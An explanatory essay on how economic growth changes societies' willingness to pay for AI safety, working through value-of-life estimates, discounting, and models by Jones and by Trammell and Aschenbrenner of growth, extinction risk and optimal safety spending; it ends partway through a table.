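# How economic growth changes willingness to pay for AI safety

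## What paying for safety means when incomes grow

Making artificial intelligence (AI) safer means giving something up. A developer may spend money on testing, set computing power aside for safety research, ship a weaker product because the stronger one misbehaves, or wait before training or releasing the next model. Parts of the literature call this sacrifice a "safety tax" or "alignment tax", but "safety cost" is a plainer term. Economic growth matters here because many people who think AI could become dangerous also think it could quickly make the world much richer. If they are right about both, societies will have to decide how much to give up for safety while their incomes are changing faster than ever before.

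A tenth of a country's output is an enormous sum to give up for safety, but if the economy doubled every year, growth would make up the loss in about eight weeks. But a safety measure that delayed growth by six months would leave output 29% below where it would otherwise have been, and a rival that did not wait would avoid that loss.

There are broadly three views on the matter:

- Growth makes safety easier to afford, because richer people get less out of each extra dollar and have more to lose by dying.
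- Fast growth makes caution more expensive, because each month of waiting postpones a bigger gain.
- Growth does little either way where people, companies and states care mainly about how they compare with others, since falling behind a rival hurts at any level of income.

### Willingness to pay, and what a life is worth

Willingness to pay is the most that a person, a company or a government would give up for a given reduction in risk. It can be much higher than the price; for example, someone might be willing to pay $1,000 for a smoke alarm that sells for $10. A safety measure is worth buying when willingness to pay for it exceeds its cost. Growth can change both, so a society that has become willing to pay more for safety may still reject a measure if its cost has risen faster.

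We can expect richer people to pay more for safety because marginal utility, the extra wellbeing a person gets from one more unit of consumption, falls as consumption rises. Economists describe how fast it falls with a curvature parameter, γ, where marginal utility is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ. Doubling someone's consumption halves their marginal utility if γ = 1, known as logarithmic utility, and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2.

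If γ = 1, giving up a tenth of consumption reduces wellbeing by the same amount at every income, so it hurts a billionaire as much as a clerk. If γ = 2, the loss halves each time income doubles, and after five doublings it is one thirty-second of what it was. Considering only the loss from paying, a rich society can therefore spare a tenth more easily than a poor one only if γ is above 1. The benefit of safety may also grow with income, since a richer life is more worth keeping. The wealth effect is the whole change in willingness to pay that comes from being richer, with prices and risks unchanged.

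A decision-maker also has to mark down future benefits relative to the same benefits today, and the discount rate is the rate at which they do so. The textbook formula, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, is r = ρ + γg. Here ρ is plain impatience, g is the growth rate, and γg reflects that people who are richer later will get less out of an extra dollar. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a discount rate of 3%, and $100 received in ten years is worth $74 now. With growth of 69% a year, the discount rate is 70% and the same $100 is worth nine cents.

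A catastrophe ten years away can still matter substantially in a fast-growing economy. The γg term discounts extra dollars because they are worth less to richer people, but it doesn't discount the value of staying alive, which is what measures against catastrophe protect.

Governments value survival using the value of a statistical life, the total people pay to avoid one expected death, which economists infer from many small risks. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to save one life on average. US policy uses roughly this figure. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies it to AI and estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this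 could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much risk the money removes. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considered, even without counting future generations.

These numbers are very large compared with any existing safety budget. The $10 million figure comes from small risks and can't be scaled up proportionally without limit, because a 20% risk of death would then be valued at $2 million a person, which most people do not have. Countries also don't reliably behave as the figure implies they should. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, against a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows that a rich country will accept a large economic loss. But at $10 million per life, removing a 0.3% risk was worth $30,000 a person,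 or more than 30% of a year's output, so the country gave up less than a seventh of what that value would justify. The comparison is rough, since the lost activity did not remove the whole risk and nobody chose all of it. How willingness to pay rises with income depends on the formula used for the value of life, so the argument that growth helps safety depends heavily on that formula too.

### Being rich and getting richer

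"Growth" can mean a high level of income or income that is rising at a fast rate, and the two can push willingness to pay in opposite directions.

Marginal utility and the value of a statistical life depend on the level of income, while the share of output lost by waiting depends on the growth rate. A rich country growing at 1% a year has a lot to spend and loses about 1% of output from a one-year delay. A poor country whose output doubles every year has little to spend and loses half. Knowing only that a society is growing is therefore not enough to tell which of these it resembles.

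An economy transformed by AI would eventually resemble both. If it doubled every year, it would be 32 times as rich after five years, and a year's delay would still leave its output at half what it would otherwise have been.

However, a higher growth rate raises the cost of delay immediately, while the level of income takes time to rise. On the day that growth jumps from 2% to 69% a year, nobody is richer than the day before, and income won't double for another year, but the cost of a six-month wait has already risen from 1% of output to 29%. So if both forces are real, an acceleration might at first make people less willing to accept delay, and only later make them more willing to spend money on safety. If the dangerous period came early, that willingness to spend could come too late.

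Expected growth also has two opposing effects on willingness to pay. A person who will be twice as rich next year has a reason to put off paying for safety, because a tenth of this year's income is only a twentieth of next year's. They also have a reason to be careful now, because they have more to stay alive for. Which effect is stronger depends on γ and on whether they can wait until they are richer to address the risk, which they can't do if it arrives before the extra income.

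### A share, a delay and a slower rate

Safety costs come in at least three forms, and growth affects each differently. If output grows continuously at rate g, it multiplies by e^(gt) over t years. Three rates illustrate the pattern: 2% a year, which is ordinary for a rich country; 20%, which no large economy has sustained; and 69%, at which output doubles every year.

If a society spends a tenth of its output on safety each year, the output left for everything else falls by a tenth once and then grows at the old rate. With a growth rate of g, this sets the society back by −ln(0.9)/g years, the time growth takes to make up the lost tenth.

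**A delay.** Everything happens six months later than it would have. At any later date, output is lower by the fraction 1 − e^(−g/2).

With **a lasting cut in the growth rate**, the society grows a tenth more slowly than a rival that started at the same level, for example at 1.8% a year instead of 2%, or about 62% instead of 69%. After t years, it is behind the rival by the fraction 1 − e^(−0.1gt), where g is the rival's growth rate.

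| | 2% a year | 20% a year | 69% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for output to double | 35 years | 3.5 years | 1 year |
| Setback from giving up 10% of output | 5.3 years | 6 months | 8 weeks |
| Output lost through a six-month delay | 1% | 10% | 29% |
| Gap after five years of growing a tenth more slowly | 1% | 10% | 29% |
| Gap after ten years of growing a tenth more slowly | 2% | 18% | 50% |

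The row for a tenth of output shows that the equivalent loss of progress shrinks from five years to eight weeks as growth rises from left to right. The row for a six-month delay shows the equivalent loss of output growing by a factor of almost thirty. The society's values are the same in every column. When growth is faster, giving up a fixed share of output sets the society back by less time, while a fixed delay makes it lose more output. A fair amount of the disagreement about growth and safety comes from some people thinking of a sacrifice fixed in output and others of one fixed in time.

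The rows for a six-month delay and for five years of slower growth hold identical numbers because a party that grows a tenth more slowly for five years loses a tenth of that time, which is six months. But if the slower growth continues, the party keeps falling further behind, whereas a delay ends. After twenty years at the right-hand rate, the slower party has a quarter of its rival's output.

One form of cost can also turn into another. If the tenth of output comes out of consumption, growth carries on as before, but if it comes out of investment in new machines and research, growth slows and the cost compounds. Recurring delays also slow growth. Waiting just over five weeks every year has the same effect as lowering the growth rate by a tenth, so a "short pause" before each new AI model may belong in the last two rows of the table. Evidence is needed to determine which form the real costs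 of AI safety take.

The sums also assume steady growth. If growth levelled off at some ceiling, a society that had waited six months would reach it six months late and then be as well off as one that had not waited, so the 29% gap would be temporary. A rival could still do a lot of damage while the gap lasted, which is partly why it worries governments more than it worries a planner considering only one society.

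### How fast things are growing in 2026

The American economy as a whole belongs in the left-hand column. Real output grew at an annual rate of 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's release page, *GDP Price Index* (2026). The agency first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4% and then raised it to 4.3%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision to consumer spending and to business investment in software and the AI build-out. A single quarter is weak evidence of the trend, since growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and averaged about 2.3% over the four quarters to September 2026. Even at a sustained 4.3%, the economy would take more than sixteen years to double.

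AI companies and their suppliers are growing at a different rate. Nvidia, which makes most of the specialised chips that AI runs on, took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That was slightly more than double the figure a year earlier, which closely matches the right-hand column. The company expected about $130 billion for the following quarter.

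The boom extends well beyond one firm. Industry data show that worldwide chip sales rose 24.1% from the previous quarter to $517.7 billion in the third quarter (Chen, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, 2026). September's sales were nearly two and a half times those of a year earlier (EconoTimes, *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%*, 2026). The industry's forecasters expect growth to slow, with sales rising about 44%, from $1.8 trillion in 2026 to about $2.6 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion*, 2026).

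Revenue at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has grown faster than the rate in any column of the table. It reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year before, according to figures from the company's filing for a stock market listing reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%, but if it continued at 47%, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

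The growth rates imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the company had been six months further back on the same growth path, its third-quarter revenue would have been 72% lower. The American economy, at its recent growth rate, would be about 1% smaller if it were six months further back. A six-month delay can therefore be negligible for the public while seeming close to ruinous to the developer. These figures are only an illustration, because a real pause would not simply move a company back along its sales curve, but the gap between them is large enough to remain after substantial correction.

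Fast sales growth also does not make a company rich in the sense that the wealth effect requires. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, mainly because it was buying computing power at short notice and at high prices, but also because of charges for matching employees' donations. It still made a profit on an adjusted measure that excludes those charges and stock-based pay, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. So it could pay for a good deal of safety if it chose to, but it could not easily wait.

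The boom, meanwhile, has done little to raise household consumption. Brown reports that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October, even though personal income rose by 0.7%. As of late 2026, delay costs a small number of companies much more than it used to, but the public has barely begun to gain the wealth that might make it more willing to pay for safety.

### Forecasts of much faster growth

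The two right-hand columns matter for whole economies only if growth speeds up a lot. Some researchers expect that it will. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the amount of research AI can do grows about 25-fold a year. This is because the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. This growth changes little while AI does a small part of all research. Once AI does as much research as humans do, total research effort grows much faster, and the paper forecasts a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

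The forecast is about technology, not output, but it can be roughly converted into output growth. A century of 2% growth squeezed into ten years is 20% growth a year, the middle column of the table. The paper also predicts that progress will be uneven, with mathematics and computer science advancing quickly and fields that depend on long or expensive experiments, such as drug development, advancing more slowly. It predicts that human deliberation and institutional timetables will speed up much less than technology. A safety review that needs six months of human thought will therefore still take roughly six months, while the cost of that delay rises.

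The researcher Carl Shulman describes even faster growth in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do what the most capable humans can.) If AI and robots could do all the work, growth would depend on how quickly the machine economy could copy its own parts, rather than on the number of people. According to the interview's introduction, a doubling every few months may be a conservative guess, since some organisms copy themselves in days. If output doubled every four months, which is faster than any rate in the table, a six-month delay would leave output 65% lower than it would otherwise be.

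Rob Wiblin, interviewing Shulman, objected that computers have been improving for decades while growth has been flat or falling for fifty years. Shulman answered that computers have so far done only a small part of the economy's tasks. They became billions of times better at arithmetic without making the world billions of times richer, because everything else that production needs did not keep up. He estimates that each doubling of computing power has historically produced roughly a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, and he expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI becomes able to replace human workers throughout the economy.

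That explains the past well, but it also supports a sceptical argument. If one lagging input was enough to hold back the gains from arithmetic, then energy, construction, clinical trials, permits or reluctance could hold back the gains from AI, and many economists expect such bottlenecks to do so. Shulman's reply holds only if AI and robots relieve nearly all of these bottlenecks together. The output figures for 2026 cannot yet settle this, because AI appears in them largely as spending on data centres, chips and software, which a country would record whether or not its investors were right about the returns.

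## The case that growth makes safety easier to afford

Economists first worked out this argument for health care. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) sought to explain why health rose from 5.2% of American spending in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. Insurance and expensive new treatments explain part of the increase, but health's share has risen in almost every rich country, however it pays for care. Hall and Jones attribute the increase to rising incomes. A household with two cars gains little from a third, but an extra year of life gives it another year to enjoy everything it already has.

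In their simplest model, a person's lifetime wellbeing is life expectancy multiplied by the wellbeing of one year. A planner splits income between consumption, which makes each year better, and health care, which adds years. The best ratio of health spending to consumption is the percentage gain in life expectancy from 1% more health spending, divided by the percentage gain in a year's wellbeing from 1% more consumption. The second percentage shrinks as people get richer, so health should take a growing share of income unless the first shrinks even faster.

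### What a year of life is worth to richer people

The same reasoning leads to a formula for how much people should pay to survive, which Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies to AI. It starts from the wellbeing that a person gets from a year with consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here γ is the curvature and ū is a constant. Economists usually leave out such a constant because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which one people choose. But it matters when one of the outcomes is death, which has a value of zero in the formula, because ū then determines how much better it is to be alive. If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and approaches zero as consumption grows, so the value of a year of life can never exceed ū.

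Dividing u(c) by marginal utility, c^(−γ), turns the value of the year into money. Dividing again by c turns it into a multiple of a year's consumption:

v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

If γ = 1, this becomes v(c) = ū + ln c. Jones starts with a 40-year-old American whose life is worth $10 million and who can expect to live another 40 years. Each of those years is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000, so v(c) is about 6 today. If today's consumption is set to 1, ū must be 6, 7 or 6.5 for γ = 1, 2 or 3, and the rest of the table follows from these values.

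| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | v(c) if γ = 1 | v(c) if γ = 2 | v(c) if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 27 | 103.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 69 | 649.5 |

For a small risk, the share of a year's consumption worth paying to avoid it is v(c) times the chance of losing a year. An American today should give up 0.6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing that year. Someone ten times as rich should give up 0.83% if γ is 1, and 6.9% if γ is 2. If γ were 0.5, with the same starting point, v(c) would fall towards 2 as consumption grew, and the rich would give up a smaller share than the poor. So the wealth effect is strong only if γ is well above 1.

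Hall and Jones take γ = 2 as their central case, citing research on saving, asset prices and labour supply. At that value, the best health share in their model exceeds 30% by the middle of this century. With γ at 1.01, the best share slowly declines instead, because each extra dollar of care buys less additional life and the value of life rises too slowly to compensate. Hall and Jones also report that individuals' health spending within the United States rises less than proportionally with their income. This is awkward for their model, but they suspect that insurance hides the predicted effect by limiting people's choices.

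In his 2016 article *Life and Growth*, Jones explains that because consumption has diminishing returns, "economic growth naturally tilts spending toward preserving life". He extends this idea from medicine to dangerous technology. Some inventions raise consumption but also kill people, and as people get richer it may be best for them to slow growth or direct research toward saving lives. In one version of his model, which Jones calls "Russian roulette", every advance carries some chance of killing everyone. If γ, which measures how quickly the returns to consumption diminish, is above 1, a social planner stops advancing at some finite level of technology.

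The table shows why. Suppose an advance would permanently raise consumption by 1% but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending the world. At today's consumption, that risk is as bad as losing 0.6% of consumption, so the advance is worth making. After consumption has doubled, with γ at 2, the same risk is as bad as losing 1.3%, so the richer society turns the advance down. On this argument, getting richer can make people willing to accept slower growth in exchange for safety.

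### Risk that rises and then falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether a society can grow its way out of the danger of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. Their model tracks the hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens given that none has happened yet:

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume if they spent nothing on safety. The planner chooses x, the share of that consumption people keep, so actual consumption is C = Ax. People give up the remaining share, 1 − x, for safety, perhaps through a ban on a dangerous production process or a budget for detecting pandemics. The exponent α sets how quickly technology raises the danger, β sets how much giving up consumption reduces it, and δ̄ only sets the scale.

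The paper's worked example uses α = 1 and β = 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society whose technology doubles could therefore keep its consumption constant, put the entire gain into safety, and halve its risk. This is possible whenever β is larger than α. The paper assumes this condition holds, because otherwise the only way to avoid catastrophe would be to let consumption shrink towards zero.

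If the planner gives up another 1% of consumption, people lose wellbeing in proportion to C^(1−γ), and the hazard rate δ falls by β%. The sacrifice is worth making if β × δ × V is larger than C^(1−γ), where V is the expected value of the future. When people are poor and technology is still fairly harmless, the loss of wellbeing is large and there is little risk to remove. The planner therefore sacrifices nothing, x stays at 1, and the hazard rate rises with technology. As growth continues, the loss from a 1% sacrifice shrinks while the hazard rate and the value of the future grow. Eventually β × δ × V equals C^(1−γ), and from then on the planner continuously lowers x to keep them equal.

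If γ is above 1, the hazard rate then falls. Its path over time is a Kuznets curve, an inverted U familiar from work on pollution, in which a harm rises and then declines as income grows. The paper acknowledges that a society which does nothing for safety until a particular date is unrealistic. If the first few dollars of safety spending were extremely effective, people would start paying earlier, while risk was still rising, but the long-run path would be the same.

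Whether the decline is fast enough depends on γ. Once the planner is paying for safety, the hazard rate must equal C^(1−γ)/(βV). If γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, so V has one too, and the hazard rate falls fast enough as consumption grows that its sum over all future years is finite. This leaves some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, V keeps growing and the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. The sum of 1/t over all future years is infinite, so catastrophe eventually happens. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level, which also makes eventual catastrophe certain.

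The example uses a γ of 1.5, impatience of 2% a year and growth of 2% a year. Year 0 is 1949, when two superpowers first had nuclear weapons, and year 75 is roughly the present, when the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year. Society starts to pay for safety around year 100, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%.

The hazard rate falls very slowly after its peak of about 0.18% a year. If we extend the formulas another century, people would be giving up about 70% of what they could consume, and the hazard rate would only be back to roughly today's 0.1%. More than nine tenths of all future risk comes after people start giving up consumption for safety. Growth does lead this society to spend heavily on safety, but at 2% growth a year it takes centuries to become safe.

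### What speeding up does

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then imagine that technology leaps forward by ten years today. The hazard rate immediately rises from about 0.1% to 0.12% a year, so the leap would look reckless to anyone living through it. But it also skips ten years of exposure, which would have carried about 1.1% of cumulative risk, and raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

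That gain comes from less time in danger, not from a greater willingness to pay, since the society would have spent nothing on safety in any of the skipped years. Wealth still matters because it leads to the later spending on safety. Without that spending, the hazard rate would keep rising forever, and the leap would achieve nothing because there would be no safe future to reach sooner.

The effect is much larger for the growth some people expect from AI. If growth rose from 2% to 20% a year and stayed there, society would spend a tenth as long at each level of technology. Cumulative risk would fall by at least nine tenths, which raises the chance of survival in the example from 65% to about 96%. Stagnation makes catastrophe certain in this model, because a constant risk eventually produces one. The paper compares stagnation to returning to 1924 over and over. The hazard rate was probably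 lower then, but each repeat of the past century would include its nuclear standoffs.

Expected growth also raises V, which increases the benefit of every sacrifice made today, even before anyone is richer. But the ceiling on wellbeing limits this effect. In the worked example, V is already about 70 and can never exceed 100, however rich people expect to become. If V were 100, society would start paying for safety when technology was about 34% above today's level instead of 65%. So with these numbers, expecting enormous wealth makes it worthwhile to start paying sooner, but not now.

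All of this assumes that safety policy adjusts to technology immediately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't, because the tools that reduce risk improve with time regardless of how fast technology grows. In this example, the chance of survival is about 14% if technology grows with the square root of time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows with time to the power 1.5. AI may well resemble this case more than the optimistic one, since Forethought forecasts that institutions will speed up much less than technology.

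The result also weakens if danger comes from the act of developing technology. The model so far covers state risk, which depends on what technologies exist, as with a stockpile of warheads. Under transition risk, each new experiment might go wrong, and the hazard rate depends on the pace of development raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, running two experiments at once is as risky as running them one after the other, so speeding up doesn't change the total risk unless policy responds, but if ζ is above 1, speeding up adds risk.

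The condition is easier to meet when policy responds to risk. Once society is paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 in the example. Faster development makes each year more dangerous, so the planner sacrifices more, and one year's sacrifice protects against everything going on that year. According to the paper, some precautions work this way more than others. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases covers any number of laboratories, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Testing AI models one by one looks more like the equipment. Before society starts paying for safety, which is the present day in the example, the limit on ζ stays at 1. If all the risk were transition risk, stopping development completely would be safest.

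In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which growth rate would minimise total risk. They conclude that it is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that growing more slowly than this does not make a society safer. A passage from the new version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that the safest rate may be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, though it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger. A safest rate above zero can still be far below the rate at which AI is advancing, so the newsletter's conclusion that pausing only prolongs exposure does not follow.

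### How much spending the value of life supports

In his 2025 paper, Jones tries to set a budget for AI safety, which neither of these models is meant to do. His benchmark is the 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during the pandemic, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount. In earlier work with Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a death rate of 0.44%.

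In Jones's model, AI poses a single risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period, and society can spend part of its income each year to reduce it. The baseline risk is 1%, and even unlimited spending could remove only half of it. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline sets the curvature of utility at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

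The answer changes a lot when he varies one assumption at a time. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if at most a fifth of the risk can be removed. It rises to 29.5% if he counts one future generation as large as the present one.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is far higher than current spending.

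These figures look too high for the paper's own inputs. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk. Jones estimates that when the risk arrives, the rest of an average person's life will be worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing that much risk is worth only about 0.3 years of GDP. Even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Yet the recommended 15.8% a year comes to more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade. The mismatch seems to arise because the model includes the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

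When the cost of all ten years is counted, Jones's baseline supports no spending. The model supports about 2.6% of GDP a year if one future generation counts, and about 8% if the risk is 5% instead of 1%. The higher risk is not outlandish, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. So the case for a very large budget still holds for people who think the risk is several times his baseline, or who care about those not yet born, but for a selfish society facing a 1% risk it is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers.

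The corrected version also shows the wealth effect. If income doubles while a dollar still buys the same reduction in risk, the value of a life in dollars quadruples, because γ is 2. The first dollar of safety spending then brings about $1.70 in benefits instead of 42 cents. The best budget rises from nothing to about 3% of income, and to about 6% if income doubles again. After a third doubling, the share falls slightly. Society would willingly pay more for the same reduction in risk, but its spending has already removed most of the risk it can.

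### Who does the choosing

In all of these models, a single planner weighs the costs and benefits for everyone. Carl Shulman's lasting objection to this literature is that treating safety policy as one collective decision is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A commenter quoted it under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), an early version of Aschenbrenner's argument that he posted online.

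Shulman suggested applying the same method to nuclear war. A planner acting for the whole world would spend nothing on detonating nuclear weapons, so there would be no arsenals. Such a planner would also have prepared for a coronavirus pandemic after SARS, and would fund much more research on clean energy and AI safety than governments do. In reality, even the largest country receives only a small part of the benefit when it reduces a global risk. Politicians think about their terms in office, and states arm themselves because they fear one another. Shulman argued that if people solved these problems, they could have very low risk and high consumption at once. If they don't, the level of consumption isn't the main factor, because fear of being conquered can motivate dangerous projects at any income.

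Shulman's objection has two parts, free-riding and rivalry, and growth affects them differently. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a country with 4% of the world's people that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would treat V as one twenty-fifth of its true value. It would not start paying for safety until technology was more than eight times as advanced as the planner would require. At 2% growth it would start more than a century late, with the hazard rate at about 1.5% a year instead of 0.18%. Growth does eventually overcome free-riding, and at 20% a year the delay would be little more than a decade. Rivalry is harder for growth to overcome. A state that fears conquest has more to lose as it gets richer, and so do its rivals, so the wealth effect doesn't make either of them more willing to fall behind.

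*Summary* (Harris 2023) describes other doubts that the philosopher David Thorstad raised about Aschenbrenner's 2020 model. In that model, danger comes from consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. The ability to make pathogens, for instance, is dangerous whether or not anyone sells a product based on it. Thorstad also questioned whether putting more people to work on safety would reduce the risks enough. People would probably also use technology for deflecting asteroids in mining and war, and it might make asteroids more dangerous. Even if the model describes what a society should do, real societies may not do it.

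Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model answers Thorstad's criticism. It does answer the first point, because the hazard rate now rises directly with technology. Their reply to the second point is that if spending cannot buy safety, meaning β is not larger than α, catastrophe will happen however fast the economy grows. This is logically sound, but it gives no reason to think that spending can buy safety.

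Trammell replied to another reader of the 2019 post that most of today's hazard probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, rather than from further growth. If 80% of it does, stopping growth would lower a hazard of 1% a century only to 0.8%. This was a guess from 2020, before the recent advances in AI, and someone who thinks the next few AI models are the main threat would put the share much lower. Aschenbrenner, writing as leopold, argued that growth has one advantage over direct spending on safety, whose effect may fade. Even slightly faster growth for a single year makes people richer, and so willing to spend more on safety, from then on.

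The 2024 paper comes closest to answering Shulman in its conclusion, which lists the limits of its result. It says the result is not an argument against regulating risky technology, since growth lowers risk in the model largely by making severe regulation arrive sooner. It also acknowledges that the model assumes optimal policy, and that without it the benefit of faster growth could shrink or reverse. It cites work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

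They still place the burden of proof on those who want to slow growth. For slower growth to be safer, they write, the policy failure would have to be "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of getting rich sooner. Shulman's example of nuclear weapons suggests that such failures can last a long time, since the world still has thousands of warheads despite growing several times richer since 1945.

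## The case that fast growth makes caution more expensive

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner makes society safer by giving up consumption, which doesn't slow technological progress. With AI, the growth and the danger may come from the same machines. If so, society would reduce the danger mainly by running fewer of them or running them later, losing the growth they would have produced. A year without AI lowers output by 0.5% if AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, but by 18% if it adds 20 points, even if the danger is the same.

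### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones turns this trade-off into a rule in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in a journal in 2024. In his simplest model, society chooses T, the number of years to run an AI that raises consumption at rate g and each year has a probability δ of killing everyone. When the AI stops, growth stops too, and survivors consume c = c₀e^(gT) from then on. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT). To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

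Society therefore wants to make e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) as large as possible. One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to wellbeing, where u′(c) is marginal utility. The same year has a probability δ of destroying everything, an expected loss of δ × u(c). Dividing both by c × u′(c) leaves a gain of g and a loss of δ × v(c), where v(c) is again the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Society should keep going until the two are equal, at a level of consumption c* where

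v(c*) = g/δ

For the average American today, a year of life is worth about 6 years' consumption, so v(c) is about 6. If consumption grows 10% a year (g) and the annual risk of extinction is 1% (δ), g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v(c) reaches 10. With γ at 1, v(c) rises slowly, and consumption must grow 55-fold to get there. That would take 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With γ at 2, consumption needs to rise only 57%, which would take 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

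Doubling δ to 2% changes both answers to zero. The ratio falls to 5, and a year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones chose both values of δ for illustration, and nobody knows the true risk to within a factor of two.

Under the rule, AI is worth starting only if δ is below g/6, so the highest yearly risk that society should accept rises in proportion to growth. The table also applies the rule to two faster growth rates.

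| | AI growth of 10% a year | 20% a year | 69% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest yearly risk at which AI is worth starting | 1.7% | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| Years to run AI at 1% risk a year, if γ = 1 | 40 | 70 | 91 |
| Total risk of extinction, if γ = 1 | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Years to run AI at 1% risk a year, if γ = 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Total risk of extinction, if γ = 2 | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The first three rows support the view that fast growth makes people less cautious, but the last two don't. With γ at 2, a society growing at 69% a year takes only 3.3 years to become rich enough to stop, so it accepts slightly less danger in total than a slower society would, even though it accepts more in any one year.

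The risk a person should accept also depends on income. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v(c) of only 2.5 and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. Someone ten times as rich as the average should accept less than 0.15% for the same growth. In *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024), Jones said that poorer countries might therefore be the most willing to take the risk. He also worried that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

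Jones's simple model overstates in one respect how much society loses by being cautious, because it assumes there would be no growth without AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) instead assumes that the economy grows at 2% a year whenever the AI is off. If growth with AI is 10%, society then gives up only 8 points of growth by turning it off, and extinction would destroy a future that would have been richer even without AI. At that growth rate and 1% risk, with γ just above 1, the best period for running AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, society should not run it at all.

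### Why longer lives are the strongest argument

A second model in Jones's article replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Society either adopts AI permanently, with some chance that everyone dies immediately, or never adopts it and grows at 2% a year. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting for each of four possible benefits from AI.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
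|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 95% | 30% | 27% |

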